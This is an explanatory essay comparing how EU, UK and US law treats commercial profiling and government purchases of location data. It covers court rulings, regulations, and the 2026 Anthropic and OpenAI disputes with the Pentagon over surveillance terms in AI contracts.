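The table applies the signs to two of the earlier test cases: the video feed that uses only its own data (A) and the advertising network that tracks people across other companies' sites (B). The regulators didn't consider either case, so some answers are debatable.

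| Sign of high risk | A. Video feed | B. Advertising network |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation or scoring, including profiling | Yes | Yes |
| Automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | No | Rarely |
| Systematic monitoring | Probably | Yes |
| Sensitive or highly personal data | Sometimes | Usually |
| Large scale | Yes, if the service is large | Yes |
| Combining datasets in ways people wouldn't reasonably expect | No | Yes |
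| Data about vulnerable people, such as children or patients | If children use it | If it tracks them |
| Innovative use of technology | Possibly | Possibly |
| Processing that prevents people from exercising a right or using a service | No | No |

The feed shows at least two signs and the network at least four, so both would normally need an assessment. The regulators give two examples that show only one sign each and are unlikely to need an assessment. One is an online shop that advertises vintage car parts to people according to what they viewed on its site, which counts as scoring. The other is an online magazine that emails the same digest to all its subscribers, which counts as large scale. A large video service's feed shows both signs because it profiles viewers and has a large audience.

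It is less clear whether the feed also counts as systematic monitoring. The regulators defined such monitoring as processing used to "observe, monitor or control" people. That seems to describe a viewing log, but they didn't count the car parts shop's record of viewed items as monitoring. They were worried about people who don't know who is collecting their data or can't avoid the collection. That describes people tracked by an advertising network much better than people who open a video app.

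A company that needs an assessment must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and its measures against them. It doesn't have to publish the result. If the risk remains high despite those measures, it must consult the regulator. A company that skips a required assessment can be fined up to €10 million or 2 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But a company that carries out the assessment properly may go on profiling people, so regulators can use the nine signs to decide where to look first, but the signs don't establish what a company may do.

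### Does the service need the data?

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal ground for using personal data. Companies that profile their users have mostly relied on three grounds: a contract with the user requires the profiling, the company has a legitimate interest in it, or the user consented to it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2023) examined all three in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*, Case C-252/21. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, had objected to Facebook linking users' accounts to data from Meta's other services and from other companies' websites and apps.

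The court interpreted the contract ground narrowly. The processing must be "objectively indispensable", meaning that the main purpose of the contract can't be achieved without it. The judges accepted that personalized content is useful, but doubted that a social network needs it, since the company could offer an equivalent service without it. A video service that uses only its own data has a somewhat better argument, because its users may have joined mainly for the personal feed, but it could show them popular or recent videos instead.

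A company that relies on a legitimate interest to process personal data must tell users what the interest is and process only what is strictly necessary for it. Even then, the users' rights may outweigh the interest, as they did for personalized advertising on Facebook. According to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, this was because users wouldn't expect even a free service to process their data this way without consent, the data was potentially unlimited, and Meta monitored a large part, if not almost all, of their online activity.

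The ruling is stricter still about sensitive data, which includes data on health, religion, politics and sexual orientation. If a Facebook user visits a gay dating site and Meta links the visit to the user's account, Meta is processing sensitive data, which the GDPR prohibits unless an exception applies. One exception covers data that people have plainly made public themselves. The court held that users don't make their data public by visiting a website. Clicking a "Like" button on the site makes the data public only if the user has already explicitly chosen to let an unlimited number of people see it.

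### How much data, and for how long?

The GDPR's principle of data minimization limits a company to the data it needs for its purpose. In *Maximilian Schrems v Meta Platforms Ireland Ltd* (2024), Case C-446/21, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that this principle bars a social network from using all the personal data it obtains to choose advertisements, without regard to how old the data is or what it reveals. Schrems, a privacy campaigner, had complained that he received advertisements aimed at gay people, although he hadn't put his sexual orientation on his Facebook profile.

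The ruling covers data collected "either on or outside that platform", so a company can't avoid it by using only data from its own service. A video service that chose advertisements based on everything a person had ever watched, with no time limit and no separate treatment of films about illness, would probably break the rule even if it placed no trackers on other sites. The court didn't say how many months of data would be acceptable. Its ruling concerns advertising, so although a service that uses old viewing records only to rank videos must still follow the minimization principle, the court didn't decide how.

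Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel. The court held that this didn't allow Meta to collect other data about his orientation from partner websites and apps and use it for personalized advertising. So a public statement about one fact doesn't give a company permission to research the subject further. This matters for language models because they can infer a good deal from a single remark.

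### "Constant surveillance" and "continuously monitored"

The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, had earlier dealt with mass data collection that served governments. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it struck down an EU directive that made phone and internet companies keep records of their customers' communications for six months to two years, so that the authorities could use them against serious crime. The records showed who had contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. The court thought that keeping and using this data without telling people was likely to create "the feeling that their private lives are the subject of constant surveillance".

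Nine years later, the court used similar words about a company. It said Meta's tracking could give a user "the feeling that his or her private life is being continuously monitored", as quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The change from "surveillance" to "monitored" may not mean much, because the Meta case came from a German court and German uses the verb *überwachen* for both ideas.

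The feeling of being under constant surveillance played a different part in each decision. In 2014, it helped show how serious the interference with privacy was, and the court annulled the directive largely because it covered practically everyone, including people with no connection to serious crime. In 2023, the court considered the feeling when weighing Meta's interests against those of its users. It didn't object that Meta had no reason to suspect its users, and it accepted that valid consent could make the tracking lawful, whereas nobody could have refused the data retention required by the directive.

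The two rulings support part of Amnesty's argument about corporate surveillance. They show that Europe's highest court thinks commercial tracking can intrude on private life in much the same way as records kept for a government. But the court gave companies a way to justify their tracking, so the rulings don't support Amnesty's further claim that the rule against indiscriminate state surveillance should apply to companies.

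### What counts as agreement

Whether a company may track somebody can depend on that person's consent. Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the company has to prove that it was. The EU court held in 2019 that a pre-ticked box isn't enough, because people may fail to untick it. In a British case, a tribunal held that people who had subscribed to a newsletter from the pro-Brexit campaign Leave.EU hadn't agreed to receive marketing for insurance.

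In the Meta case, the court decided that users can validly consent to data use by a company that dominates its market, but that the company's dominance is "an important factor" in deciding whether they were free to refuse. Users must be able to reject the data use without giving up the whole service, and the company may have to offer them an equivalent service without that data use, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". Meta has since offered Europeans paid, ad-free versions of Facebook and Instagram.

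None of this settled what happens when someone clicks "agree" but is in no state to choose freely. A former problem gambler, known in court as RTM, sued the company behind Sky Betting and Gaming over events between 2017 and 2019, arguing that its profiling and targeted marketing had led him to gamble and lose more. According to the lawyers Todd and Norkute, he found out that the company had hundreds of data points about him, along with extensive third-party data, and had used them to build "propensity" models designed to predict and influence his gambling.

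The High Court ruled for RTM in January 2025. The judge accepted that RTM had taken deliberate steps that indicated consent, but held that his addiction had impaired his ability to choose, which made the consent invalid. Under this approach, the same click could count as valid consent from one customer but not from another.

In *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (2026), the Court of Appeal in London reversed the decision and held that the test for consent is objective. A company must show that the person signified agreement through a statement or clear action, usually ticking a box, and that this met the four conditions. The company doesn't have to prove what was in the person's mind, and the person's own vulnerability isn't relevant to whether they consented. The judges thought the High Court's approach would leave companies uncertain about their obligations. They added that the law generally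 holds people to unwise or even irrational decisions if they have the legal capacity to make them. The High Court had found that RTM "wanted the direct marketing material", and perhaps even craved it.

The betting company and the ICO, which intervened in the appeal, had both suggested a compromise in which a gambling problem could affect consent if the company knew or should have known about it. The Court of Appeal rejected this too, because courts would have to investigate two states of mind instead of one. But Lord Justice Warby, who wrote the judgment, suggested other ways to protect vulnerable people. If a customer tells the company about a condition that casts real doubt on their ability to choose, their agreement might not be "unambiguous". The processing might also be unfair, and therefore unlawful, if the company knew or should have known that something was overriding the customer's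 will.

On the evidence in the appeal, the company built its customer profiles mainly from people's own transactions with it. It used cookies to personalize advertising on other companies' sites, but there was no evidence that it used them for the emails and offers RTM complained about. A company can therefore profile customers largely from first-party data and still face a serious claim that it used the profiles against their interests. The company's counsel conceded that it couldn't rely on its legitimate interests to market gambling to someone it had grounds to know was a problem gambler.

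The Court of Appeal sent the case back to the High Court, where RTM's claim that the processing was unfair remains undecided. He has also asked the UK Supreme Court (2026), in *Hestview Limited and another v RTM*, to consider whether consent has a subjective element, and in September it gave him permission to appeal on part of his case. For now, the objective test stands. It is much easier for a company to apply than a subjective one, since no website can assess a visitor's state of mind. But under it, people can validly consent to profiling that they would be far better off without, and their protection then depends mainly on the requirement that the processing be fair.

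### Turning personalization off

Some laws let people opt out of profiling whether or not they consented at the start. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version of each recommender system that is "not based on profiling". This is one of the few laws that directly address case A. It doesn't prohibit the personalized feed or require the alternative to be the default, so a service can keep profiling everyone who never changes the setting. The requirement also covers how the service ranks videos, not what it records, so the service may still log what someone watches after they switch feeds.

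The option to turn off profiling is of little use if the company keeps turning it back on. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court found that Facebook and Instagram made the feed without profiling hard to reach and switched people back to the personalized feed when they reopened the app. The court ordered Meta to let Dutch users make a lasting choice of feed. Meta said it would appeal.

The Digital Services Act is stricter about advertisements. It bans online platforms, apart from small ones, from using profiling based on sensitive data to choose which advertisements to show, and from using profiling at all to choose advertisements for users they are reasonably certain are children. Both bans apply even if the user consents and even if the platform collected the data itself. A video platform with a legal ground for using the data could therefore recommend a documentary about depression to someone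 who had watched several, but it couldn't use the same profiling to show them an advertisement for a supplement.

The distinction in California's privacy law almost matches the one between cases A and B. The law defines "cross-context behavioral advertising" as targeting advertisements to someone based on their activity across businesses, sites, apps or services other than the one "with which the consumer intentionally interacts". Californians can tell a company not to share their data for this purpose, and their browser can send the instruction automatically. The definition covers an advertising network that follows people from site to site, but not a video service that chooses advertisements from its own viewing log, however detailed the log is.

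The November 2024 draft of California's rules on automated decisions would have covered behavioural advertising based on a person's activity within a company's own service, and would have let people opt out of it. The state's privacy agency dropped this part in 2025 after objections from businesses and the governor. The final rules took effect in January 2026, and companies must comply with the main requirements on automated decisions from January 2027. Those requirements cover decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, and expressly exclude advertising. Companies that sell personal data or share it for cross-context advertising must still assess the risks.

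### What the profile does to people

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. The FTC relies mainly on its power to act against unfair or deceptive practices. Under federal law, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause "substantial injury to consumers" that they can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Consent can affect whether people could have avoided the injury, but it isn't a separate requirement.

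All three parts of the FTC's unfairness test count against a broker that sells records of people's visits to clinics. Exposure can cost somebody a job or put them in danger, people can't avoid a company they have never heard of, and it is hard to see what they gain from the sale. This helps explain why the FTC has had more success with location brokers than with recommender systems. A video service could reply that its users chose the service, like the recommendations and can leave. The FTC would have a better case if the service had hidden what it did with the data, because the agency could then argue that the practice was deceptive.

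The EU's AI Act prohibits a few uses of AI, and three of these bans are relevant to profiling by companies. The three bans have applied since February 2025, when the European Commission also published guidelines on how it interprets them. The guidelines do not bind courts.

The first ban covers AI that manipulates or deceives people, or exploits vulnerabilities such as age, disability or poverty. It applies only if the system also materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The Commission's guidelines distinguish this from lawful persuasion and do not treat personalized advertising as inherently manipulative. An ordinary feed would rarely reach this threshold, given that personalization added little to persuasion in the largest experiments. A betting company that used AI to find addicted customers and send them offers late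 at night would come much closer.

The second ban, on social scoring, applies to companies as well as governments. It prohibits using AI to rate people over time by their social behaviour or personal traits if the score leads to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment out of proportion to what they did. If a video service rated its viewers' reliability from what they watched late at night, and a landlord used the rating to reject tenants, this would probably be unlawful because renting a flat has nothing to do with watching films. Using the same data to suggest another film wouldn't be. The Commission's guidelines also exclude targeted advertising that uses relevant data and complies with other EU laws, but say it could still fall under the ban if, for example, it led to exploitative price differences.

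The third ban prohibits AI systems that build or expand face recognition databases through "untargeted scraping" of images from the internet or security cameras. This wording matches Clearview's method almost exactly, and the ban applies whether the customer is a police force or a private company. Unlike the other two bans, it doesn't require proof that the system harmed or disadvantaged anybody. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 and added a ban on AI apps that create fake nude images of people, but it kept these three.

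American states have begun to regulate prices set with personal data. Since November 2025, New York has required most businesses that set prices using an algorithm and a customer's personal data to display the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". A retail trade group sued, arguing that the requirement violated its members' freedom of speech, but a federal judge dismissed the case. A shop can still charge one customer $12 and another $10 for the same item if it shows both the notice. The notice doesn't have to say which customer got the lower price. The law also doesn't require a notice from a shop that charges everyone the same price but shows new parents its most expensive thermometers first.

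A Maryland law that took effect in October 2026 prohibits large food shops and grocery delivery services from using personal data to charge a particular customer a higher price. But it is hard to decide which baseline to compare that price with. A shop could raise its standard price and then use the same data to decide who gets a discount.

### Factors the laws share

These laws differ in purpose, but they keep returning to the same facts about a practice.

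| Factor | Where it matters |
|---|---|
| Whether the data comes from other companies' services | The nine signs, the Meta ruling, California's advertising opt-out |
| How sensitive the data is | The GDPR, the nine signs, the Digital Services Act's advertising bans |
| How much data the company uses, and from how long a period | The nine signs, the Schrems ruling |
| Whether people could refuse | Consent under the GDPR, the feed without profiling, FTC unfairness |
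| Whether the use fits the setting in which people gave the data | The GDPR, the social scoring ban |
| How the result affects the person | FTC unfairness, California's automated decision rules, the manipulation ban, the pricing laws |
| Whether the person is a child or otherwise vulnerable | The nine signs, the Digital Services Act, the manipulation ban |

None of the tests above depends mainly on who can look up what a named person did, though this is one of the main differences between a recommender system and a location broker. The GDPR does require companies to keep personal data secure, and the FTC's orders limit what some brokers can sell.

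Most of these laws regulate profiling without calling it surveillance. The GDPR uses "monitoring" and "profiling", California's law uses "cross-context behavioral advertising", and New York's uses "personalized algorithmic pricing" for what campaigners call surveillance pricing. An exception is the AI Act, which bans untargeted face scraping partly because, according to its preamble, the practice "adds to the feeling of mass surveillance". The preamble does not limit that concern to governments.

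## What changes when a government buys commercial data?

Most of those laws restrict companies, while the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts the government, usually requiring police to get a warrant before they search somebody's private records. Some American agencies have skipped the warrant by buying records instead. They call such records "commercially available information", which roughly means data that anyone can buy.

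### One record, from an app to an agency

Suppose a woman checks a weather app in a clinic's waiting room at 10:40 on a Tuesday. The app reads her phone's location to show a local forecast. It may also contain a software development kit, which is code from another company that the app's maker has built in. This code can send the phone's advertising identifier, its coordinates and the time to a location broker. If the app shows an advertisement, the bid request sent to companies competing for the ad space may include the same details. In a study for the US intelligence director, the ODNI Senior Advisory Group (2022) lists both development kits and advertising auctions as sources of the data that brokers sell.

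The broker adds the row to billions of others and sells access to them, or sometimes gives it away. According to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *How mass surveillance from online advertising puts journalists at risk* (2026), an American broker gave Belgian journalist Nicolas Baudoux two weeks of tracking data from mobile devices. The data was enough to identify people, and Baudoux could see where a colleague had been.

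Government agencies can get the same kind of product. In January 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), a US military agency, told Congress that it was funding another agency to buy smartphone location data. The data covered the whole world and the seller didn't mark which records came from the United States, so the DIA sorted the records as they arrived and put the American ones in a separate database. Staff could search that database only with approval from the agency's lawyers, compliance office and senior leaders. The DIA had given permission five times in two and a half years.

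The woman's row could reach the DIA this way even though nobody suspected her of anything. It would contain only what the broker already had. The approval rule would limit who could search for her, but the rule was internal, so no judge had to approve the purchase or any of the five searches.

### What the intelligence director's panel found

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the 18 US intelligence agencies. Avril Haines, then its director, set up the panel because so much data had come onto the market, according to ODNI's *DNI Haines Statement on Declassified Report on Commercially Available Information* (2023). The panel finished its report in January 2022, and ODNI released a partly censored version in June 2023. The report covers only data that the public can buy. The official definition in the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Commercially Available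 Information* also includes data that companies voluntarily supply only to governments.

Agencies treated purchased data as "publicly available information", a category that once meant sources such as newspapers and telephone directories. The panel thought this classification no longer made sense. When the government wrote Executive Order 12333, its main rules for intelligence agencies, people who wanted privacy could ask for an unlisted number and usually keep their names out of the newspaper. Today, few people know that their phone's location data is sold or are able to stop the sale.

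The ODNI Senior Advisory Group concluded that, under the old category, the rules also "essentially encouraged" agencies to buy data. Agencies are supposed to use the least intrusive method that will work, and the CIA's rules place collecting public information among the least intrusive. But buying the movements of a million people may invade privacy more than getting one suspect's records through a targeted search.

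The panel found that the agencies didn't clearly know what data they had bought. Earlier searches of purchasing records had failed to establish this, so the panel's first recommendation was to build a catalogue. It also asked for common standards and better protection for sensitive data. It didn't recommend a ban, because it was convinced the data was valuable for intelligence and because foreign governments can buy it too. The agencies' examples of its use included tracing a hacking group's servers and studying how people move after natural disasters.

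The panel wrote that the government would never have been allowed to make billions of people carry tracking devices or to keep "flawless records of all their reading habits", but that smartphones and web tracking had done this without the government's help. An agency could use the data to identify everyone who attended a protest. The panel also warned that officials could abuse purchased data for personal reasons, since some had already used other intelligence to spy on romantic partners.

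The rules have tightened since then. ODNI (2024) published a framework that gives sensitive purchased data special treatment. According to *Intelligence-community rules for sensitive commercial data*, a signed policy that requires assessment, approval and reporting later replaced the framework, and ODNI amended that policy in February 2025. In September 2026 ODNI published its first report on the purchases. Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, describes the report as short but says it includes new statistics on how much sensitive data the agencies buy. Federal law enforcement agencies publish nothing comparable.

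### What the FBI and immigration agencies buy

The best recent evidence about the FBI comes from a Senate hearing on 18 March 2026. In 2023, Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, had testified that, to his knowledge, the bureau was not buying location data derived from internet advertising, although it had in the past. At the 2026 hearing, Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, asked Wray's successor, Kash Patel, whether this was still true and whether he would promise not to buy Americans' location data.

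Patel made no such promise. "We do purchase commercially available information", he said under oath, adding that the purchases were consistent with the Constitution and with federal law on electronic communications (FedScoop, 2026). He named only this broad category and didn't say what the bureau had bought or how much. Several news outlets took his answer as an admission that the FBI buys location data, which is the natural reading given the question. Wyden also pressed the DIA's director about location data, according to Biometric Update's *FBI, DIA pressed on purchases of Americans’ phone location data*.

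The law that Patel cited restricts what phone and internet companies may hand over to the government, but a broker that collects data from apps usually isn't one of those companies. The broker can therefore sell an agency the same location data that the law protects in a phone company's records, which helps explain why agencies go to brokers.

The evidence about immigration authorities comes mostly from leaks and the press. In July 2026 the news site 404 Media obtained a document listing the tools available to officials across Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Cushing, who writes for the blog Techdirt, reports that the list included apps that identify people by their faces and location data harvested from smartphones. ICE had also paid Clearview AI. In March, Techdirt had reported on documents about the border agency's use of advertising data to track people's movements. The list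 of tools is good evidence of what ICE officials can do, but not of how many people they have looked up or whether they had a reason each time.

### When do police need a warrant?

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government. It doesn't bind a company acting on its own, so such a data broker can't violate it by tracking a phone, however closely. Since 1967 the Supreme Court has generally held that officials conduct a search when they intrude on something a person keeps private, if society accepts that expectation of privacy as reasonable.

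For a long time, people mostly lost that expectation of privacy once they gave information to a company. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine. CCIA, a technology industry association, traces it to two cases from the 1970s, in which the court held that police needed no warrant for a suspect's bank records or for a list of the numbers he had dialled. The court reasoned that the suspects had handed over this information voluntarily. If courts applied the doctrine strictly to smartphone data, very little of it would be private.

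The court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Without a warrant, police investigating a series of robberies had made a phone company hand over seven days of records showing which cell sites a suspect's phone had connected to. The court held that this was a search because the records gave an intimate view of a person's life and nobody could realistically avoid creating them. They also covered everyone and reached back in time, so police didn't have to decide in advance whom to follow.

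On 29 June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court extended this to data from apps. Somebody had robbed a credit union in Virginia in 2019, and police had no suspect. They got a "geofence" warrant, which requires a company to disclose whose phones were inside a set area. Google first supplied records without names for 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the building during the hour around the robbery. It then supplied two hours of movements for nine users the officers had selected, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's.

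A geofence search starts with a place and looks for people, much like mass surveillance in Clarke's sense. This search was small, but Google went from receiving its first geofence warrant in 2016 to receiving more than 11,000 in 2020.

The government argued that police hadn't carried out a search, because Chatrie had chosen to turn on Google's Location History and officers had obtained only two hours of data. The majority rejected both points. Location History recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within 20 metres, and could show which floor the phone was on. Google kept prompting people to turn it on, and warned Android users that their devices wouldn't "work correctly" otherwise. The court also held that the Fourth Amendment applies regardless of how much data officials take. Even a short record can reveal a visit to a doctor or a political meeting.

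The vote was six to three, and Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five of the six. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but reasoned that the records were Chatrie's own papers, like a diary that Google was keeping for him. In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito argued that Chatrie had shared his location voluntarily and that the ruling wouldn't help him, since courts can usually admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under a warrant. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) says Alito is probably right that the ruling won't help Chatrie.

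The court left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid. It is therefore still unclear whether police can ever write a lawful geofence warrant, or whether they can demand the names of everyone who searched for a certain phrase online.

### Does the rule cover a purchase?

In *Chatrie*, police had a warrant and Google had to obey it, so the court had no purchase to rule on.

| How an agency gets location records | Can the company refuse? | Does the agency need a warrant? |
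|---|---|---|
| It orders a phone company to supply a week of records | No | Usually, since *Carpenter* |
| It orders Google to supply a few hours of records | No | Usually, since *Chatrie* |
| It buys the records from a broker | Yes | Unsettled, and agencies have bought without one |

The DIA told Congress in 2021 that it didn't read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant to buy data for intelligence purposes. The ODNI Senior Advisory Group took no position on this reading but suggested four theories that might support it. Some purchased data, such as a topographical map, affects nobody's privacy. Some personal data falls outside *Carpenter*, so the third-party doctrine still applies. Intelligence work may qualify for an exception that ordinary policing doesn't. And the seller may be entitled to consent on its own, just as someone can let the police into a shared house while a housemate is out.

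*Chatrie* considerably weakens the second theory for phone locations, because the court refused to treat an ordinary phone user as having given up privacy by using an app. The third theory was never much help to an FBI agent investigating a robbery. The fourth is largely unaffected, since neither case involved a willing seller. But comparing a broker to a housemate seems odd, because a housemate has a right to be in the kitchen, while the woman in the clinic has never heard of the broker and didn't knowingly give it access to her data.

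Supporters of the purchases also make a simpler argument, that the FBI shouldn't be the only customer barred from buying data that a hedge fund, a private detective or a foreign spy can buy. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, defended the practice on roughly these grounds at the March hearing, where he treated the data as legitimate to buy, according to The Washington Times (2026). Wyden called the practice an "outrageous end run around the Fourth Amendment", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Kash Patel Admits the FBI Is Buying Private Data on Americans*.

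Both sides can find support in the wording of *Chatrie*. The majority wrote that police intrude on privacy when they "demand" location records, which suggests that compulsion matters. Elsewhere it wrote that police intrude when they "acquire" or gain access to the records, which would include buying them. The court's official summary, which isn't part of the opinion, adds that just by doing ordinary things with their phones, users don't share private information that "can be freely passed on to the government."

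The case for requiring a warrant seems stronger, at least for location records that an agency can connect to one phone. The Supreme Court's reasons concerned what the records reveal and how little choice people had about creating them, and neither changes when the agency pays for the records. The best counterargument is that the data is publicly available, because the court has long held that people can't expect privacy in what they knowingly show everyone. But hardly anyone knowingly offers a record of their clinic visit for sale. A lower court could still reasonably decide that an agency doesn't need a warrant when the seller is willing, and agencies can keep taking that view until one of these disputes reaches the Supreme Court.

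Congress could settle the question without waiting for the courts. In 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have required a court order for many such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it. Wyden and a Republican senator, Mike Lee, have since introduced the Government Surveillance Reform Act, which would require federal agencies to get a warrant before buying Americans' personal information from brokers, according to Particle.news' *At Senate Hearing, FBI Confirms It Buys Americans’ Location Data From Brokers*. A House committee's intelligence bill, H.R. 5167, is milder. It has sections on auditing the agencies' spending on purchased data, briefing Congress every quarter and deleting data about Americans that agencies collected incidentally. Congress would learn more about the purchases, but agencies could still make them. In November 2026 Sherman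 was still calling on Congress to make law enforcement agencies disclose what they buy.

### What Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about

Unsettled law on government purchases of commercial data contributed to a public dispute in early 2026 between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic supplied its Claude models for classified military work under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In January, the Pentagon asked AI companies for unrestricted access to their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why Anthropic is suing the Pentagon*.

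Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that the Pentagon would contract only with companies that accepted "any lawful use". Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused this condition on 26 February. The Pentagon had threatened to stop using Claude, to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and to invoke a law that can compel companies to produce goods for national defence. Amodei pointed out that the last two threats contradict each other, because one implies that Claude is a danger and the other that it is essential.

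Amodei wrote that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that this surveillance is legal only because the law "has not yet caught up" with AI. Each record may be harmless alone, but AI can combine them into a full picture of anyone's life, automatically and for a very large number of people. Experiments on linking anonymous accounts to real names suggest that part of this can already be done for little money.

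The Pentagon's position, as OpenAI later described it, was that mass domestic surveillance is already illegal and that it had no plans to do it. If so, a promise to stay within the law would cover everything Anthropic wanted. The two sides could therefore both oppose "mass surveillance" and still disagree about a real case. Suppose an office in the Pentagon buys the location histories of 50 million Americans and asks a model to list everyone who attended two particular protests. For Amodei, this is mass surveillance whether or not it is legal. For someone who defines the term by what the law forbids, it may not be, because no court has clearly ruled that the purchase is illegal. (The query might break other rules, such as those against monitoring people merely for exercising their right to protest.)

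Amodei's definition is also limited, because Anthropic objected only to domestic surveillance and supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. And a company that restricts how an elected government may lawfully use its product is claiming a good deal of influence over policy. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon has authority over military decisions and could choose another supplier.

The Pentagon carried out one of its threats on 4 March, when Anthropic received a letter designating it a supply chain risk. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, called the designation legally unsound and argued that most customers were unaffected because it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. Anthropic then sued over whether the Pentagon could apply the label, so even a complete victory for either side wouldn't necessarily settle what counts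 as mass surveillance.

### How OpenAI's contract changed in three days

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon the day after Anthropic's refusal. It claimed to have the same red line against using its technology for "mass domestic surveillance". *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) quotes the contract, whose wording was a good deal weaker. The contract allowed the Pentagon to use the system for "all lawful purposes" but barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons’ private information", as consistent with a list of existing laws and orders.

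This left two gaps. Monitoring under any constraint, such as the DIA's rule on internal approval, is arguably not "unconstrained". And since intelligence agencies classify purchased data as publicly available, a lawyer could argue that it isn't "private information". On that reading, the first version would have allowed the practice Amodei had complained about.

After heavy criticism, OpenAI announced additional wording on 2 March. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the original deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

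| | First wording | Added on 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| What the Pentagon may not do | "Unconstrained monitoring" | "Domestic surveillance", including "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" |
| Data | "Private information" | Includes "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information" |
| People protected | US persons | US persons and nationals |
| Does intention matter? | Not stated | Yes, the use must be intentional |

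The addition closes the gap for purchased data. It also omits the word "mass", so on its face it protects even a single American. In this respect it is stricter than OpenAI's own red line. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, wouldn't use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. That presumably excludes the DIA too.

### What "intentionally" and "domestic" leave out

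The new wording forbids using the system "intentionally" for domestic surveillance. Suppose an analyst looking for foreign agents asks the model to examine every phone that went near an embassy in Washington last month. Of the 4,000 phones, 3,900 belong to Americans. The analyst is looking for the other 100 but knows that the search will also reveal the Americans' movements. The contract allows this search if "intentionally" covers only what the analyst is trying to do, but not if it also covers results the analyst knows will follow. The second clause refers to "deliberate" tracking, which makes the narrower reading more likely.

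Executive Order 12333 already lets agencies collect communications outside the United States, even when they pick up Americans' messages incidentally. Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) quotes the technology writer Mike Masnick, who cited the order when criticizing OpenAI's Pentagon contract. He was criticizing the first version, but a ban on intentional surveillance does little to limit incidental collection.

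The word "domestic" and the list of protected people also exclude most of the world. A journalist in Paris gets no protection from this clause, although the broker may hold her records in the same file as Americans' records. "U.S. persons" generally means citizens and permanent residents, so a foreign student in Boston on a temporary visa would probably be unprotected too. OpenAI hasn't published a definition of "domestic", and it is unclear whether an American on holiday in Rome would be covered.

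OpenAI and its critics also disagree about whether later changes in law or policy could loosen the contract's limits. One critic, Jain, told Fortune that nothing OpenAI had released would stop the Pentagon from changing its own policies. OpenAI replies that such changes wouldn't loosen the limits because the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today. The published extracts don't clearly say so. They refer to "applicable" law, which could also mean the law in force when the system is used. According to The Intercept (2026), OpenAI's muddled explanations during the week only raised more doubts.

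Besides the wording, OpenAI relies on cloud-only access to its models, software that checks for forbidden uses, and staff with security clearance who work alongside the government. These checks could catch an analyst who openly asks for a list of protesters. They may work less well on a file of coordinates and identifiers that nobody has labelled as American, since even the DIA had to sort its data before it knew which of it was American.

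The agreement also binds only the Pentagon. The FBI and ICE belong to other departments, so even a perfect clause in this contract would not have affected the purchases that senators were asking about two weeks later.

### Does the seller's profiling change too?

If only states can carry out mass surveillance, it begins when the government buys the woman's row, although the row hasn't changed. The Fourth Amendment works similarly, because it doesn't apply to the broker's conduct until the government is involved.

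The company's decisions determine what an official can get. Google used to keep Location History on its own servers. In July 2025 it moved the records to users' phones, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for them. Users can still see where they have been. The law on warrants had not yet changed, and the police were as interested as before. Google's choice about storage probably did more to limit these searches than a single court ruling could.

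Brokers that sell location data to anyone also sell it to governments that the Fourth Amendment doesn't bind. Satter wrote in *US troops are reportedly being targeted using location data, Pentagon says* (May 2026) that military officials had received reports of adversaries using commercial location data to target American forces in war zones. Even if Congress made the FBI get a warrant for every purchase, those adversaries could still buy the data, perhaps through a front company. Only limits on collecting or selling the data would stop them, and the FTC's orders against location brokers impose some of these limits.

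The seller's conduct matters before any state gets involved. A location broker is already selling surveillance, and a government is a customer with unusual powers to act on what it finds. A video service that keeps its viewing log to itself is in a different position, even though a court could order it to hand over someone's history. Banks and libraries can receive the same kind of order, and that doesn't make them surveillance operations. A judge normally reviews the reason for a request before ordering a company to hand over records, but a government can buy data without that review.

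The weather app is harder to classify. Its maker may never have heard of the DIA, and may have added the broker's code for a small monthly payment without asking where the data would go. But the maker still chose to send a precise location when a forecast needs only the town. If the app had rounded the coordinates and left out the broker's code, the woman would have seen the same forecast, and neither the broker nor the agency could have learned about the clinic from the app.

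## Which criteria could separate recommender profiling from surveillance?

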